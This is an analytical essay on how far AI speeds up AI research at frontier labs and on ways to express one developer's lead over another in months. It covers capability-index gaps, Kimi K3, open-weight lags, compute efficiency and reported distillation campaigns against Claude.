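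No version of this formula requires the uplift of around 40 that the system card implied Anthropic would need to double its progress. With the central exponent, an uplift of 5.3 is enough. According to Greenblatt, a similar model by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gives a figure of about eight. Anthropic may have a different model in mind, or may think its poll greatly exaggerates the uplift, but it hasn't published its reasoning.

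All these figures describe the initial speedup in research. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the boost from AI has to keep growing for the pace to stay high.

### Working back from the pace

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works backwards from the pace of AI progress to how much AI has sped up research labour. She starts from METR's estimate that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before October 2025. If AI caused the doubling, algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast, since training compute isn't growing faster. Assuming labour and experiments are equally important, labour must have sped up by the square of that, or four to nine times. She guesses that the required speedup is now around ten times, because several months of research have used up ideas. She notes that this fits the Slack polls surprisingly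 well.

Her starting point is less firm than the arithmetic. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI and the rest to other causes. If the pace doubled from 1 to 2, those other causes would have raised it to 1.2 without AI, so:

progress multiplier = 2 / 1.2 = 1.67

By Greenblatt's formula, a multiplier of 1.67 requires labour to be only about 3.5 times as fast, rather than 5.3 times. With the same 80%, the ends of METR's range for the acceleration, 1.3 and 3, give multipliers of 1.2 and 2.1. But without AI, Anthropic's progress might have slowed below its old pace, in which case the multiplier would be higher than calculated here.

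METR is confident that training compute didn't grow faster, which rules out the most obvious rival explanation. Hiring is harder to rule out. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor, and Brinsa reports that Anthropic's staff had no consensus on how much of the speed-up came from AI. Another researcher described a plausible way for AI to help, saying that people used to skip experiments that took a day or two to set up and now try far more ideas. Anthropic redacted METR's reasons for settling on 80%, along with other evidence.

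The difference between a doubled pace and a doubling caused by AI matters for Anthropic's safety policy, which sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration. In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for a stock-market listing that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra thinks it already has, because the pace has doubled and AI is plausibly the reason. A multiplier of 1.67 does not meet the threshold on a stricter reading, which requires AI's help alone to double the pace.

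Outside estimates had been lower. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 had already put it at 1.5 times or more in September. Outsiders who discounted the staff polls were right that the polls exaggerated the speed-up, but appear to have discounted them too much.

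### Google's two accounts

Google's October report found that AI was automating some parts of the company's research, but that people were still involved and research as a whole had not sped up significantly. In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor behind the lab's growing capabilities. The News International also links recursive self-improvement to a faster launch schedule. Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November.

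The two accounts may not contradict each other. In the interview, recursive self-improvement meant AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors. AI could help a great deal in this way and still only offset a slowdown from other causes, so Google would have no acceleration to report. Something may also have changed after the report, whose code figures end in September. Four launches in five weeks are weak evidence of that, because a company can develop a family of models together and then release them in quick succession.

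Incentives could also explain the difference. Reporting acceleration in a safety report could bring Google closer to the limits in its safety framework, while a chief executive has reason to tell investors and recruits that AI is speeding up its own development. Neither statement should be given much weight without data.

Index scores for the newer Gemini models, along with the dates when staff first had access to them and the compute used to train each one, would show whether the trend has steepened since Argon. These data couldn't show whether AI is sustaining a pace that would otherwise have fallen. To test that, Google could give a new internal model to some randomly chosen research teams a few weeks before the others and compare how many useful improvements each group finds. Nobody would have to work without AI, which avoids the problem that spoiled METR's second trial. This would measure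 only the gain from one model over the last, so Google would have to combine several such gains to estimate the whole multiplier.

### What developers could publish

Greenblatt wants companies that cite a staff survey to publish the exact question and how long people spent on it, and to say if the survey was low-effort. He would rather hear from employees who understand the different kinds of uplift than from a representative sample. He also wants named leaders to give their views on a precisely defined measure. Ideally, a third party would ask staff at every company the same questions.

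For code, the most useful addition would be data on how researchers divided their time before AI and how they divide it now, since Kwa had to guess the share they spent on coding. Developers could also check how wordy AI's code is by having a model delete every line it can from samples of human and AI code without breaking anything. If AI's code shrank much more, the eightfold increase would be weaker evidence of a speedup.

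METR's assessment used other data that a regular disclosure could include, such as scores for unreleased models, staff numbers, growth in training compute and estimates of algorithmic progress. The date when most employees gained access to each model is particularly valuable, because a model can start to speed up research long before its public release.

Anthropic redacted much of this material. Brinsa reports that co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the redactions on commercial grounds and added that rivals could use the details to speed up their own research. That concern is reasonable for a training method or a list of bottlenecks, and publishing those could itself intensify a race, but it is a weaker reason to withhold ratios. A company could state that over a year its research staff grew by half, its experiment compute tripled and its algorithmic efficiency grew fivefold, without revealing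 how it achieved those gains. Rivals would learn that faster progress was possible, which they already know from the models.

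## Measuring the leader's lead in months

If AI speeds up research at one company more than at its rivals, that company's lead should grow. A capability index gives the lead in points, but a developer that wants to know whether it can afford six more weeks of safety testing needs it in months. The basic conversion divides the gap by the pace:

lead in months = 12 × gap in points / points gained per year

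On the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the frontier has recently gained about 14 points a year, so a follower 7 points behind is about six months behind. But analysts disagree about which models to compare, which date to count from and whose rate of progress to use, and their estimates of the gap for the same model can differ by a factor of four or more.

### Three ways to count

The simplest procedure is to find the earliest leading model that was as good as the follower's best one and count the months between their releases. yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* does this for open-weight models on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index. DeepSeek V3 matched Claude 3 Opus, which was 9.8 months older. Exact matches are rare, though, because leading developers' scores rise several points at a time.

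Bracketing deals with this by comparing the follower with two of the leader's models, one that scores just below it and one that scores just above. Suppose a follower scores 152 in June, and the leader's best score rose from 150 the previous August to 154 that November. The leader passed 152 between those two releases, so the follower is seven to ten months behind. If the leader progressed steadily between them, the lag is 8.5 months.

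The third procedure fits a line to each side's record-setting models and measures how far apart in time the lines are. It depends less on any single release, and it shows whether the gap is growing. However, a line fitted to several years of data is slow to register a change, so if a follower has risen above its old trend, the lines will overstate how far behind it is.

### Looking back and looking ahead

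OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and DeepSeek's R1 matched it on several benchmarks on 20 January 2025, 4.3 months later. *How far behind are open models?* uses this pair to separate two questions. The backward-looking question, asked in January, is how long ago the leader reached R1's level. The forward-looking question, asked in September, is how long rivals will need to match o1-preview. The answer to both is 4.3 months, but nobody could have measured it in September.

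When both sides improve along straight lines, the two leads depend on different paces:

backward-looking lead = gap / leader's past pace

forward-looking lead = gap / follower's future pace

If a leader is 8 points ahead and has been gaining 16 points a year, it reached the follower's current score 6 months ago. If the follower will gain 10 points a year, it will reach the leader's current score in 9.6 months. A company considering a pause needs the second figure, which is a forecast, but most published figures are of the first kind.

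The backward-looking lead also doesn't reflect the leader's newest model. If the leader releases a model 20 points better than its last one, the backward-looking lead stays the same, because the date when the leader passed the follower's present level hasn't changed. The forward-looking lead, however, may have more than doubled.

### Kimi K3

Moonshot AI announced its open-weight model Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. The Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, in *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*, put the gap with the U.S. at a couple of weeks. Nathan Lambert's newsletter Interconnects suggested three to five months. Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought it was at least four months, with a median guess of six.

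The blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, worked through the procedures on two indices:

| Procedure | Artificial Analysis index | ECI |
|---|---|---|
| Bracketing | 1.2 to 1.6 months | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Trend lines | 2.9 months | 6.1 months |
| Forecast of when China reaches Mythos Preview's level | – | 11 months (8.7 to 14.4) |

On the Artificial Analysis index, K3 fell between Claude Opus 4.8, released 49 days earlier, and Claude Fable 5, released 37 days earlier. These intervals appear in the table as 1.6 and 1.2 months. On ECI, K3 fell between GPT-5.3 Codex, released on 5 February, and GPT-5.4 Pro, released on 5 March.

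The two indices give different results because K3 is stronger in some areas than others. Tasks for AI agents and short programming problems make up 58% of the Artificial Analysis index, and K3 is very good at both. ECI gives more weight to mathematics, and on FrontierMath K3 did worse than GPT-5.2 Pro, which was already seven months old. If the trends continue, Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index but never on ECI.

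Epoch had not yet published an ECI score for K3, so scaling01 calculated one from the first benchmark results and got 155.5, with a 90% interval from 153.9 to 158.2. That uncertainty affects the estimated lead more than the choice between bracketing and trend lines does. By Epoch's May 2026 scores for the leading models, K3 is seven to eight months behind at the bottom of the interval and three to four months behind at the top. The central estimate is also sensitive to small changes in other models' scores. GPT-5.3 Codex scored 155.9 in Epoch's May data. If scaling01 had used that value, K3 would have fallen just below GPT-5.3 Codex instead of just above it, and the bracket would have been 5.3 to 7.1 months.

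The 11 months in the last row run from 7 April 2026, when Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, to 7 March 2027, when the Chinese trend line reaches scaling01's estimate of that model's score, 161. K3 came out just over three months into that period, and the remaining 5.5 points would take almost eight more months.

scaling01 also made the forecast separately for two Chinese companies. Moonshot's own trend reaches 161 in late December 2026, after 8.6 months, and Z.ai's reaches it about a week later. These dates conflict with the national forecast, because if Moonshot reaches 161 in December, then so does China. Lines fitted to much the same models therefore differ by two and a half months.

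Later evidence suggests that the lead was shorter still in at least one field. In their *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested K3 on 41 known flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. K3 never gained full control of the target, while the strongest models did so in 20 cases on average. But according to a joint report by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, an American developer reported in September that the newest model from Zhipu, the company behind Z.ai, could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which had been announced five months earlier. This comparison covers only one skill, so Chinese models may still take 9 or 11 months from that announcement to match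 Mythos Preview overall, but the five-month figure is the relevant one for someone defending a network.

### China and the United States

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. For each day in that period, it took the best Chinese model so far and counted the time since the first better American model came out. It treated scores within one point of each other as equal. The gap peaked at 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first beat GPT-4.

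When Epoch made this calculation, no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released in April 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 had a higher score by late January 2026, so o3's forward-looking lead over China was about nine months. That is longer than the average because o3's lead had not yet ended when Epoch did the calculation, and Epoch's method can measure a lead only up to the score the follower has reached.

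CAISI (2026), an evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro published in May, gives CAISI's newest overall estimate of the lead, about eight months. CAISI fitted a statistical model much like ECI's to the results of 35 AI models on 16 benchmarks, giving equal weight to cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800, close to GPT-5, which was eight months older. GPT-5.5, released a day before DeepSeek V4 Pro, scored 1,260. Every 200 points on CAISI's scale triple the odds of solving a task, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 12 times as high as DeepSeek V4 Pro's.

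A gap can also be stated as a percentage, which is much less informative. China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported in October that the gap had fallen to around 3%, the lowest on record. On ECI, K3's 155.5 is 3.4% below Mythos Preview's 161, a gap that would take almost eight months to close on scaling01's trend line for China. If Epoch had set the zero of its scale 100 points lower, the same gap would be 2.1%. A percentage alone doesn't measure time, so estimating the lead in months requires dividing the gap by a pace on the same scale.

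### Why 8 points became four months

Epoch also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which their developers keep on their own servers. From January to May 2026, open-weight models were behind by an average of four months and 8 points. At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap should correspond to a lag of 6.9 months.

Most of the difference comes from Epoch's rule for deciding when an open model has caught up. Epoch refits the index many times to randomly resampled benchmark scores. If the open model beats an earlier record-holder in at least 5% of those fits, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up. An open model can therefore count as having caught up with a closed one that is probably better. When Epoch required the open model's central estimate to be higher, the average gap grew to six months.

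For example, Kimi K2.6, the best open-weight model in late May, scored 151.6. The closed frontier passed that score on 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, so K2.6 was 6.3 months behind on 28 May 2026. GPT-5.2 Pro scored 2.6 points more than K2.6 and held the record until 5 February 2026. If K2.6 beat it in 5% of the fits, the gap in those fits would start on that date and be 3.7 months.

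The rest of the difference, between six months and 6.9, comes from averaging and uneven releases. Epoch counts from the day the frontier moved past the follower's level, which gives the low end of a range for the lead. The frontier also doesn't gain exactly 14 points every year. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the one between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart.

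The same rule explains an apparent contradiction between Epoch's figures. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open-weight, yet China's average lag was seven months and that of open-weight models was four. The two comparisons cover different periods, but they also use different tolerances, and a one-point tolerance is much stricter than the 5% rule. In the stricter version of the open-weight comparison, open-weight models lag by six months instead of four.

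In October 2025, Epoch AI had estimated that open-weight models lagged by three months and about 7 points. The rise to four months is weak evidence of a widening gap, since one average covers almost three years and the other covers only five months. The point gaps are even harder to compare, because Epoch likened those 7 points to the difference between o3 and GPT-5, which are only 2.7 points apart in the May 2026 data.

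### When the pace changes

Suppose the frontier stays 8 points ahead of its followers while everyone's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year:

at the old pace: 12 × 8 / 14 = 6.9 months

at the new pace: 12 × 8 / 28 = 3.4 months

The leader's lead in months has halved, even though its model is still better than the follower's by the same amount. To keep a 6.9-month lead, the leader would have to widen the gap to 16 points. Mowshowitz makes this point about K3. He thinks it is fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models were, "but the months are denser now".

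Before the acceleration that Epoch AI dated to April 2024, the frontier gained 8.3 points a year, so an 8-point lead equaled 11.6 months of progress. At the later pace of 15.5 points a year, the same lead equals 6.2 months. Some of the fall from the 14-month gap of May 2024 can therefore be explained by the faster pace, even if China did not catch up in points.

The right unit depends on the decision. A company deciding whether it has time to finish a two-month test before a rival catches up needs the lead in months. A government assessing whether its defensive systems can beat an adversary's AI needs the difference in capability, because a shorter lead in months could falsely suggest that its advantage is disappearing. Reporting both, along with the pace used to convert between them, avoids this confusion.

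### The choice of benchmarks

Testers have measured DeepSeek V4 Pro, released on 24 April 2026, on many sets of tasks, and the results show how much the measured lead depends on the tasks chosen. The UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, gives the figures for hacking tasks.

| Tests | Comparable model | Months behind |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmarks DeepSeek chose | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 | about 2 |
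| Artificial Analysis index | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 2.2 |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.5 | 5 |
| AISI's long simulated attacks | Below Claude Sonnet 4.5 | more than 7 |
| CAISI's five fields | GPT-5 | about 8 |

CAISI committed to its benchmarks before seeing the results, and some of the benchmarks are private. On three public mathematics competitions, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96% or 97%, within 3 points of GPT-5.5. On CAISI's private software test, it scored 44% to GPT-5.5's 78%, and on a largely private test of abstract reasoning, it scored 46% to GPT-5.5's 79%. The competitions were too easy to separate the models, and any training aimed at public benchmarks would have further narrowed the gap on them.

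*How far behind are open models?* measured the lag between open and closed models on 17 benchmarks. For each benchmark, it set thresholds, usually at every 5%, and measured how long after a closed model an open model passed each one. Open models were roughly four to six months behind on public benchmarks and eight to ten on private ones. They may be even further behind on everyday work, since even private benchmarks favour tasks that a computer can mark.

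Private benchmarks may also exaggerate the gap. To keep their questions secret, testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, where faulty settings can make a model perform slightly worse. OpenAI has access to most of FrontierMath's problems, and closed models' developers may have seen some of the abstract reasoning tasks during earlier tests. Such access would help closed models pass the thresholds early.

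The choice of tests affects whether the gap seems to be closing. On the Artificial Analysis index, yaroslavvb found that the gap shrank from nearly 10 months in December 2024 to between 2 and 3.5 months. *How far behind are open models?* found that it was smallest around the release of R1 in January 2025 and has grown since. In hacking, AISI measured a gap of 6 to 10 months for most of 2025 and a later gap of 4 to 7 months, with Z.ai's GLM-5.2 the strongest open model it tested. AISI also saw closed models improve rapidly in hacking up to February 2026, which may explain some of that fall, because the same difference in skill amounts to fewer months when progress is faster.

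### Gaps between companies

National averages don't show how close the leading companies are. Epoch's scores for May 2026 allow the same calculation for individual developers. The last column gives the time from the day the frontier passed each company's best score until 28 May.

| Developer | Best scored model | Points behind | Months behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 0 | 0 |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.7 | 2.8 |
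| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moonshot | Kimi K2.6 | 7.8 | 6.3 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5.1 | 9.4 | 9.7 |

Z.ai's 9.7-month lag depends on a difference of less than a tenth of a point. GLM-5.1 scored 149.94, just below GPT-5's 150.00, so the lag is measured from GPT-5's release in August 2025. If GLM-5.1 had scored 150.1, the lag would have been measured from the next record, at least two months later. Each model's score has a margin of error of several points, so a lag for one company is hardly worth quoting without a range.

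The order at the top also changes quickly. Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June, 12 days after the date of this table, and went from third place to first. Among the leading American companies, a three-month lead is about as large as the gain from one release. Trend lines are steadier. In July, scaling01 estimated that Anthropic was gaining 25 ECI points a year, Z.ai 16, and OpenAI and Moonshot about 14 each. But without Mythos Preview, whose score scaling01 had to estimate, Anthropic's figure falls to 18.

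This makes it hard for a company to claim a "significant lead", the condition Anthropic attaches to its promise to delay a dangerous model. Judged by public models, Anthropic would have had no lead in May. By July it led on ECI, but its margin over OpenAI was small compared with the error in either company's score.

### Models that developers hold back

All these estimates use release dates, but Anthropic's staff, for example, had access to a version of Mythos Preview from 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public heard of it. Correcting for such delays is simple in principle:

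lead in working models = lead in releases + leader's delay − follower's delay

If a leader typically holds its models for three months before release and a follower holds them for one, a five-month lead in releases is a seven-month lead in research. scaling01 suggests that more thorough safety testing by American companies could add about a month to the gap with China. Few companies publish the date when a model became usable internally, so correcting for these delays is mostly guesswork.

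This measure also creates an incentive to test less. A leader that spends two more months on testing seems to lose two months of its lead, even if its research is as far ahead as before. Anyone who then cites the shrinking lead as a reason to cut testing would be citing an apparent drop that the extra testing caused.

Some models never reach the public, and Epoch's comparison of open and closed models leaves out any model without enough public benchmark results. Including scaling01's estimate for Mythos Preview would have widened the gap between Kimi K2.6 and the frontier in late May from 7.8 points to 9.4. At 14 points a year, that is about eight months instead of just under seven. The backward-looking lead found by matching would not have changed.

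Release dates are still the right dates to use for some purposes. AISI treats the gap as the time defenders have to use the best closed models before anyone can download similar abilities without safeguards. That period starts when defenders get access and ends when the open model comes out, so a company's unreleased models affect it only later. Internal dates matter more for judging who will be ahead in AI research next year.

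### Leads in computing power and cost

Two models with the same score can need very different amounts of computation to reach it. K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly twice as many as DeepSeek V4, and scaling01 reports that it generally reasons less efficiently than American models. Mowshowitz adds that Moonshot ran its benchmarks at maximum effort, where K3 typically uses many more tokens than Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol in similar tests. The more computation a model needs for each answer, the fewer copies a company can run on the same chips. In a conflict, or when copies of a model do the research, the number of copies could matter as much as the score.

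For an ordinary user, however, the trailing models are often cheaper. AISI estimated that, at the developers' advertised prices, one attempt at a simulated attack cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4 Pro. On tasks that both models always solved, Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task and DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $0.28. CAISI compared DeepSeek V4 Pro with a cheaper American model, GPT-5.4 mini, and found a much smaller advantage. DeepSeek V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its cost ranged from 53% less to 41% more than GPT-5.4 mini's. Advertised prices may also be subsidized, so they are an uncertain guide to how much computation each model uses.

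A lead in computing power can be converted into months as well. Because compute grows by a roughly constant factor each year, the conversion uses logarithms:

compute lead in months = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual growth factor)

Epoch roughly estimates that OpenAI used 11 times as much compute to train GPT-5 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2.5. If training compute grows 4.5-fold a year, that ratio equals 19 months of growth. Yet K2.5 came out less than six months after GPT-5 and scored only 1.8 points lower. Moonshot was therefore much closer to OpenAI in capability than in training compute, so the estimated lead depends heavily on which of the two is measured.

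## Estimating how releases and copying shorten the lead

Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 came within 1.8 points of GPT-5 with roughly an eleventh of the training compute. If each unit of ln(effective compute) adds 6.5 points, the 1.8-point gap is a factor of 1.3 in effective compute. Moonshot therefore got about 8 times (11 / 1.3) as much from each unit of compute as OpenAI had less than six months earlier. Algorithms that improve three- to tenfold a year would account for a factor of 1.7 to 3 over that time, leaving a factor of roughly three to five unexplained.

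Some of the remainder may come from error in the compute estimate or from training aimed at benchmarks. According to Just Security, the Brookings Institution has suggested that large-scale distillation may partly explain how Chinese developers approach American performance with far less compute. Moonshot could also have learned from papers, open-weight models or former employees of other companies. A leader can cut off some of these sources by withholding a model, so it needs to know how much each one contributes.

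### Cheaper training helps leaders too

Followers catch up with old models even if they copy nothing, because training gets cheaper. Training a program to label 93% of the photographs in a standard test correctly cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford a given level of performance. The performance effect is that the same amount of money buys better performance, so the leader moves ahead. *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker et al., 2020) described the same two effects for training data.

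Suppose a follower always has one eleventh of the leader's compute and both have the same algorithms. The gap between them stays at 6.5 × ln 11, or 15.6 points, however fast the algorithms improve. The time the follower needs to reach the leader's present level does change:

months to catch up = 12 × ln(compute ratio) / ln(annual efficiency gain)

If compute stays fixed and efficiency triples each year, the follower needs 26 months to match a capability the leader already has, or 12.5 months if efficiency grows tenfold each year. Faster shared progress thus lets the follower match each capability sooner without reducing the leader's advantage in points.

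Pilz and colleagues list several conditions that change this result. If performance has a ceiling, followers close the gap because the leader can't improve beyond it. Programs that read handwritten digits, for example, passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s. The gap widens if the leader's spending grows faster than everyone else's or if the leader keeps its improvements secret. A secret method that triples efficiency adds 6.5 × ln 3, or 7.1 points, which is about six months of progress at 14 points a year. The leader keeps that advantage only until its rivals learn the method.

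The price of using a model is easier to observe than the cost of training one. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach fixed scores on five benchmarks in mathematics, science and games. They found that the price fell 47% a quarter, or 13-fold a year. The decline slowed from 66% a quarter for newly reached scores to 32% two years later. Estimates vary a lot with the benchmark. *The Price of Progress* cites an earlier analysis that found yearly falls of 24.5-fold on one set of mathematics problems and 3.2-fold on another.

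The 13-fold figure describes running models, not training them, so it doesn't belong in the formula above. Roodman and Bye also suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new capability until competitors arrive. If so, some of the early fall in price results from rivals catching up rather than helping them do so. Cheaper running does make reinforcement learning cheaper for followers, because most of the computation in that stage of training goes into generating the model's own attempts.

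### How long imitation takes in other industries

In 1981 Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner published data on 48 new products from chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies in the northeastern United States. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes how they compared the cost and time of developing each product with the cost and time of legally imitating it. On average, imitation cost about 65% as much and took about 70% as long. Nobody had yet imitated 14 of the products, so for those the innovator estimated the cost and time of imitation.

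Individual products varied widely around these averages. For about half of them, imitation took either less than 40% of the innovator's time or longer than the innovator had needed. In about one case in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original innovation, often because the innovator had practical know-how that rivals lacked. Patents offered limited protection, and rivals imitated 60% of the successful patented products within four years.

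Mansfield and colleagues counted imitation time from the start of the imitator's own research, so the lead after launch also depends on when rivals begin that research. Using data from 100 American firms, Mansfield found in 1985 that rivals generally learned of a decision to develop a product within 12 to 18 months, and learned in detail how a new product or process worked within about a year.

Suppose a product takes an innovator 24 months to develop. An average imitator would need about 70% as long, or 17 months. If the imitator starts on the day of the launch, the innovator has a 17-month lead. If it instead hears of the project 12 to 18 months in and starts at once, it gains 6 to 12 months before the launch, and the lead shrinks to between 5 and 11 months.

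These numbers are a poor forecast for AI because Mansfield's imitators had to build factories and start up production, while a rival AI developer can use chips it already owns. But the distinction between head start and imitation time still applies, and researchers need separate evidence on each.

### Ideas, weights and people

When rivals learn from an announcement that something is possible, that knowledge leaves few traces. The best measure would be how long after the announcement each rival moved staff and chips to the new approach. Rivals have records of these moves, but outsiders usually have to infer the dates from papers, job advertisements and interviews.

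Citations make published methods easier to trace. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* measures the most common delay between a scientific paper and the papers that cite it, and finds 3.3 years between firms. The same approach gives 4.8 years for technology. AI methods spread much faster, and citations miss anything that companies don't publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's design and training in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023. If a method does become public, a follower could train small models with and without it, measure the compute saved, and convert that into points as above.

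Anyone who downloads an open-weight model starts at its level without having to imitate it, and the developer cannot take it back. Epoch AI found in 2025 that the best open models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less. That lag is an upper limit on how long a capability stays out of ordinary users' reach, but it doesn't show how much open weights help a rival developer. To measure that, researchers would have to find out which companies built on downloaded models and what those companies would have trained instead.

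Pilz and colleagues thought in 2023 that secret efficiency improvements spread mainly through employees who change companies. Researchers could compare the dates of these moves with the dates when the new employers adopt a technique. But a company often hires a specialist because it has already decided to pursue the specialist's field. A fairer comparison would be with companies whose similar offers were turned down.

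Theft is the hardest channel to measure because the public learns only of thefts that someone detects and discloses. A rival that steals a model's weights matches that model the same day, but it hasn't learned how to train the next one. The gap reopens when the leader finishes a better model, unless the rival also stole the training methods.

### What the distillation figures show

Distillation is the only channel for which developers have published large numbers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) breaks down the 16 million exchanges the company reported in February. MiniMax accounted for over 13 million, Moonshot for over 3.4 million and DeepSeek for over 150,000. The campaigns concentrated on programming, tool use and reasoning. DeepSeek prompted Claude to write out, step by step, the reasoning behind finished answers, which produces training data for a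 reasoning model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours.

Later figures are larger. In June, Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen lab had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude since April (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). By September, Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese labs and attributed 151 million exchanges to one Alibaba operation (ClawBeat, 2026, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks*). The rise could mean more distillation, better detection, or both.

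The number of exchanges is also a crude measure of copying. Nathan Lambert, in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*, estimated that the February campaigns by Moonshot and MiniMax produced 150 to 400 billion tokens, assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. He thought that amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of training. Olmo 3, an open model he worked on, used 20 billion tokens of comparable data. DeepSeek's share would have had a negligible effect.

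Anthropic argues that distillation lets competitors acquire capabilities in a fraction of the time, and that their rapid progress depends in significant part on American models. Lambert doubts that distillation is a crucial factor, or that anyone could easily measure its effect on the time gap. Training on a stronger model's outputs sometimes makes a model worse, and large-scale reinforcement learning requires a model to generate its own attempts. But he also sees distillation as a way for companies that cannot get enough chips to rent more compute, which would help explain Moonshot's results.

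*Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic* (Sokhansanj, 2026) points to DeepSeek, which is among China's strongest developers despite having by far the fewest exchanges of the three. This shows a company can do well without distilling Claude on a large scale. It is weaker evidence about distillation in general, because DeepSeek could have used other companies' models. China's Ministry of Commerce objected to the politicisation of technology trade in *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, but that objection has no bearing on how much distillation helps.

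Sokhansanj proposes that CAISI study the question, including whether open-weight models could provide the same help. Researchers could answer much of it with a controlled experiment, training copies of one model with the same compute and changing only the source of the extra training data. In an invented example, the copy without a teacher scores 150, the copy taught by an open-weight model scores 151.5, and the copy taught by Claude scores 152. Distilling from Claude then adds 2 points, or 1.7 months of progress at 14 points a year. But if Anthropic blocked all access to Claude, the follower would switch to the open-weight teacher and lose only half a point, or about two weeks.

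### Three ways to estimate what a release changed

Nobody can run that kind of experiment on the release of a frontier model, so researchers have to use other data to estimate what would have happened without the release. The simplest design compares the follower's progress before and after the release. If a follower gains 3 points in the six months before it and 8 points in the six months after, the estimated effect is 8 − 3 = 5 points. This assumes that the follower would otherwise have kept its old pace, so any gains from new chips delivered that month would be counted as an effect of the release. If news of the project leaked early, the "before" period already includes some of the effect and the estimate is too low.

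Comparing two kinds of ability removes influences that affect both. Suppose the release revealed that a model could do advanced mathematics, but revealed nothing about another ability, such as controlling robots. If the 3 and 8 points above are the follower's gains in mathematics, and its gains in robotics were 3 points before and 5 after:

effect = (8 − 3) − (5 − 3) = 3 points

The estimate assumes that the follower's progress in mathematics and robotics would have sped up equally without the release. Researchers can check whether the two sped up and slowed down together in earlier years, though that doesn't guarantee they would have continued to. The estimate is too high if the follower moved staff from robotics to mathematics, because the loss in robotics then counts as part of the release's effect on mathematics. It is too low if the new mathematical methods also improved robotics.

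The remaining design builds a synthetic comparison group. Researchers choose a weighted average of other developers that closely matched the follower's scores before the release, then see how that average developed afterwards. If 70% of company A plus 30% of company B fits the follower's history, and the two later gain 6 and 4 points:

expected gain = 0.7 × 6 + 0.3 × 4 = 5.4 points

The follower gained 8 points, so the estimated effect is 2.6 points. This estimate assumes that the match holds after the release and that the release did not affect companies A and B. A public launch that every developer reads about violates the second assumption.

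The synthetic group may work better for distillation, since developers differ in how much they distil. But the newsletter Interconnected argues that independent Chinese labs distil because they are short of good data, while labs inside large technology companies can use data from the rest of the business. Comparing the two groups would mix the effect of distillation with the effect of having more data. Interconnected also noted that Anthropic had not caught the big companies' labs distilling. Anthropic later accused Alibaba of it, which ruled out one of the most obvious candidates for a comparison group.

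MiniMax's sudden switch offers a better opportunity to estimate what distillation contributed. Researchers could compare MiniMax's progress in programming and tool use, which it targeted, with its progress in abilities it didn't target. But MiniMax presumably chose the fields where Claude was strongest and where MiniMax most wanted to improve, so it may have been putting its own research effort there too. The comparison would then overstate distillation's contribution.

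### Did o1 bring R1 forward?

DeepSeek released R1 4.3 months after OpenAI released o1-preview. The effect of o1 on R1's timing is a different quantity:

months brought forward = date of R1 without o1 − actual date of R1

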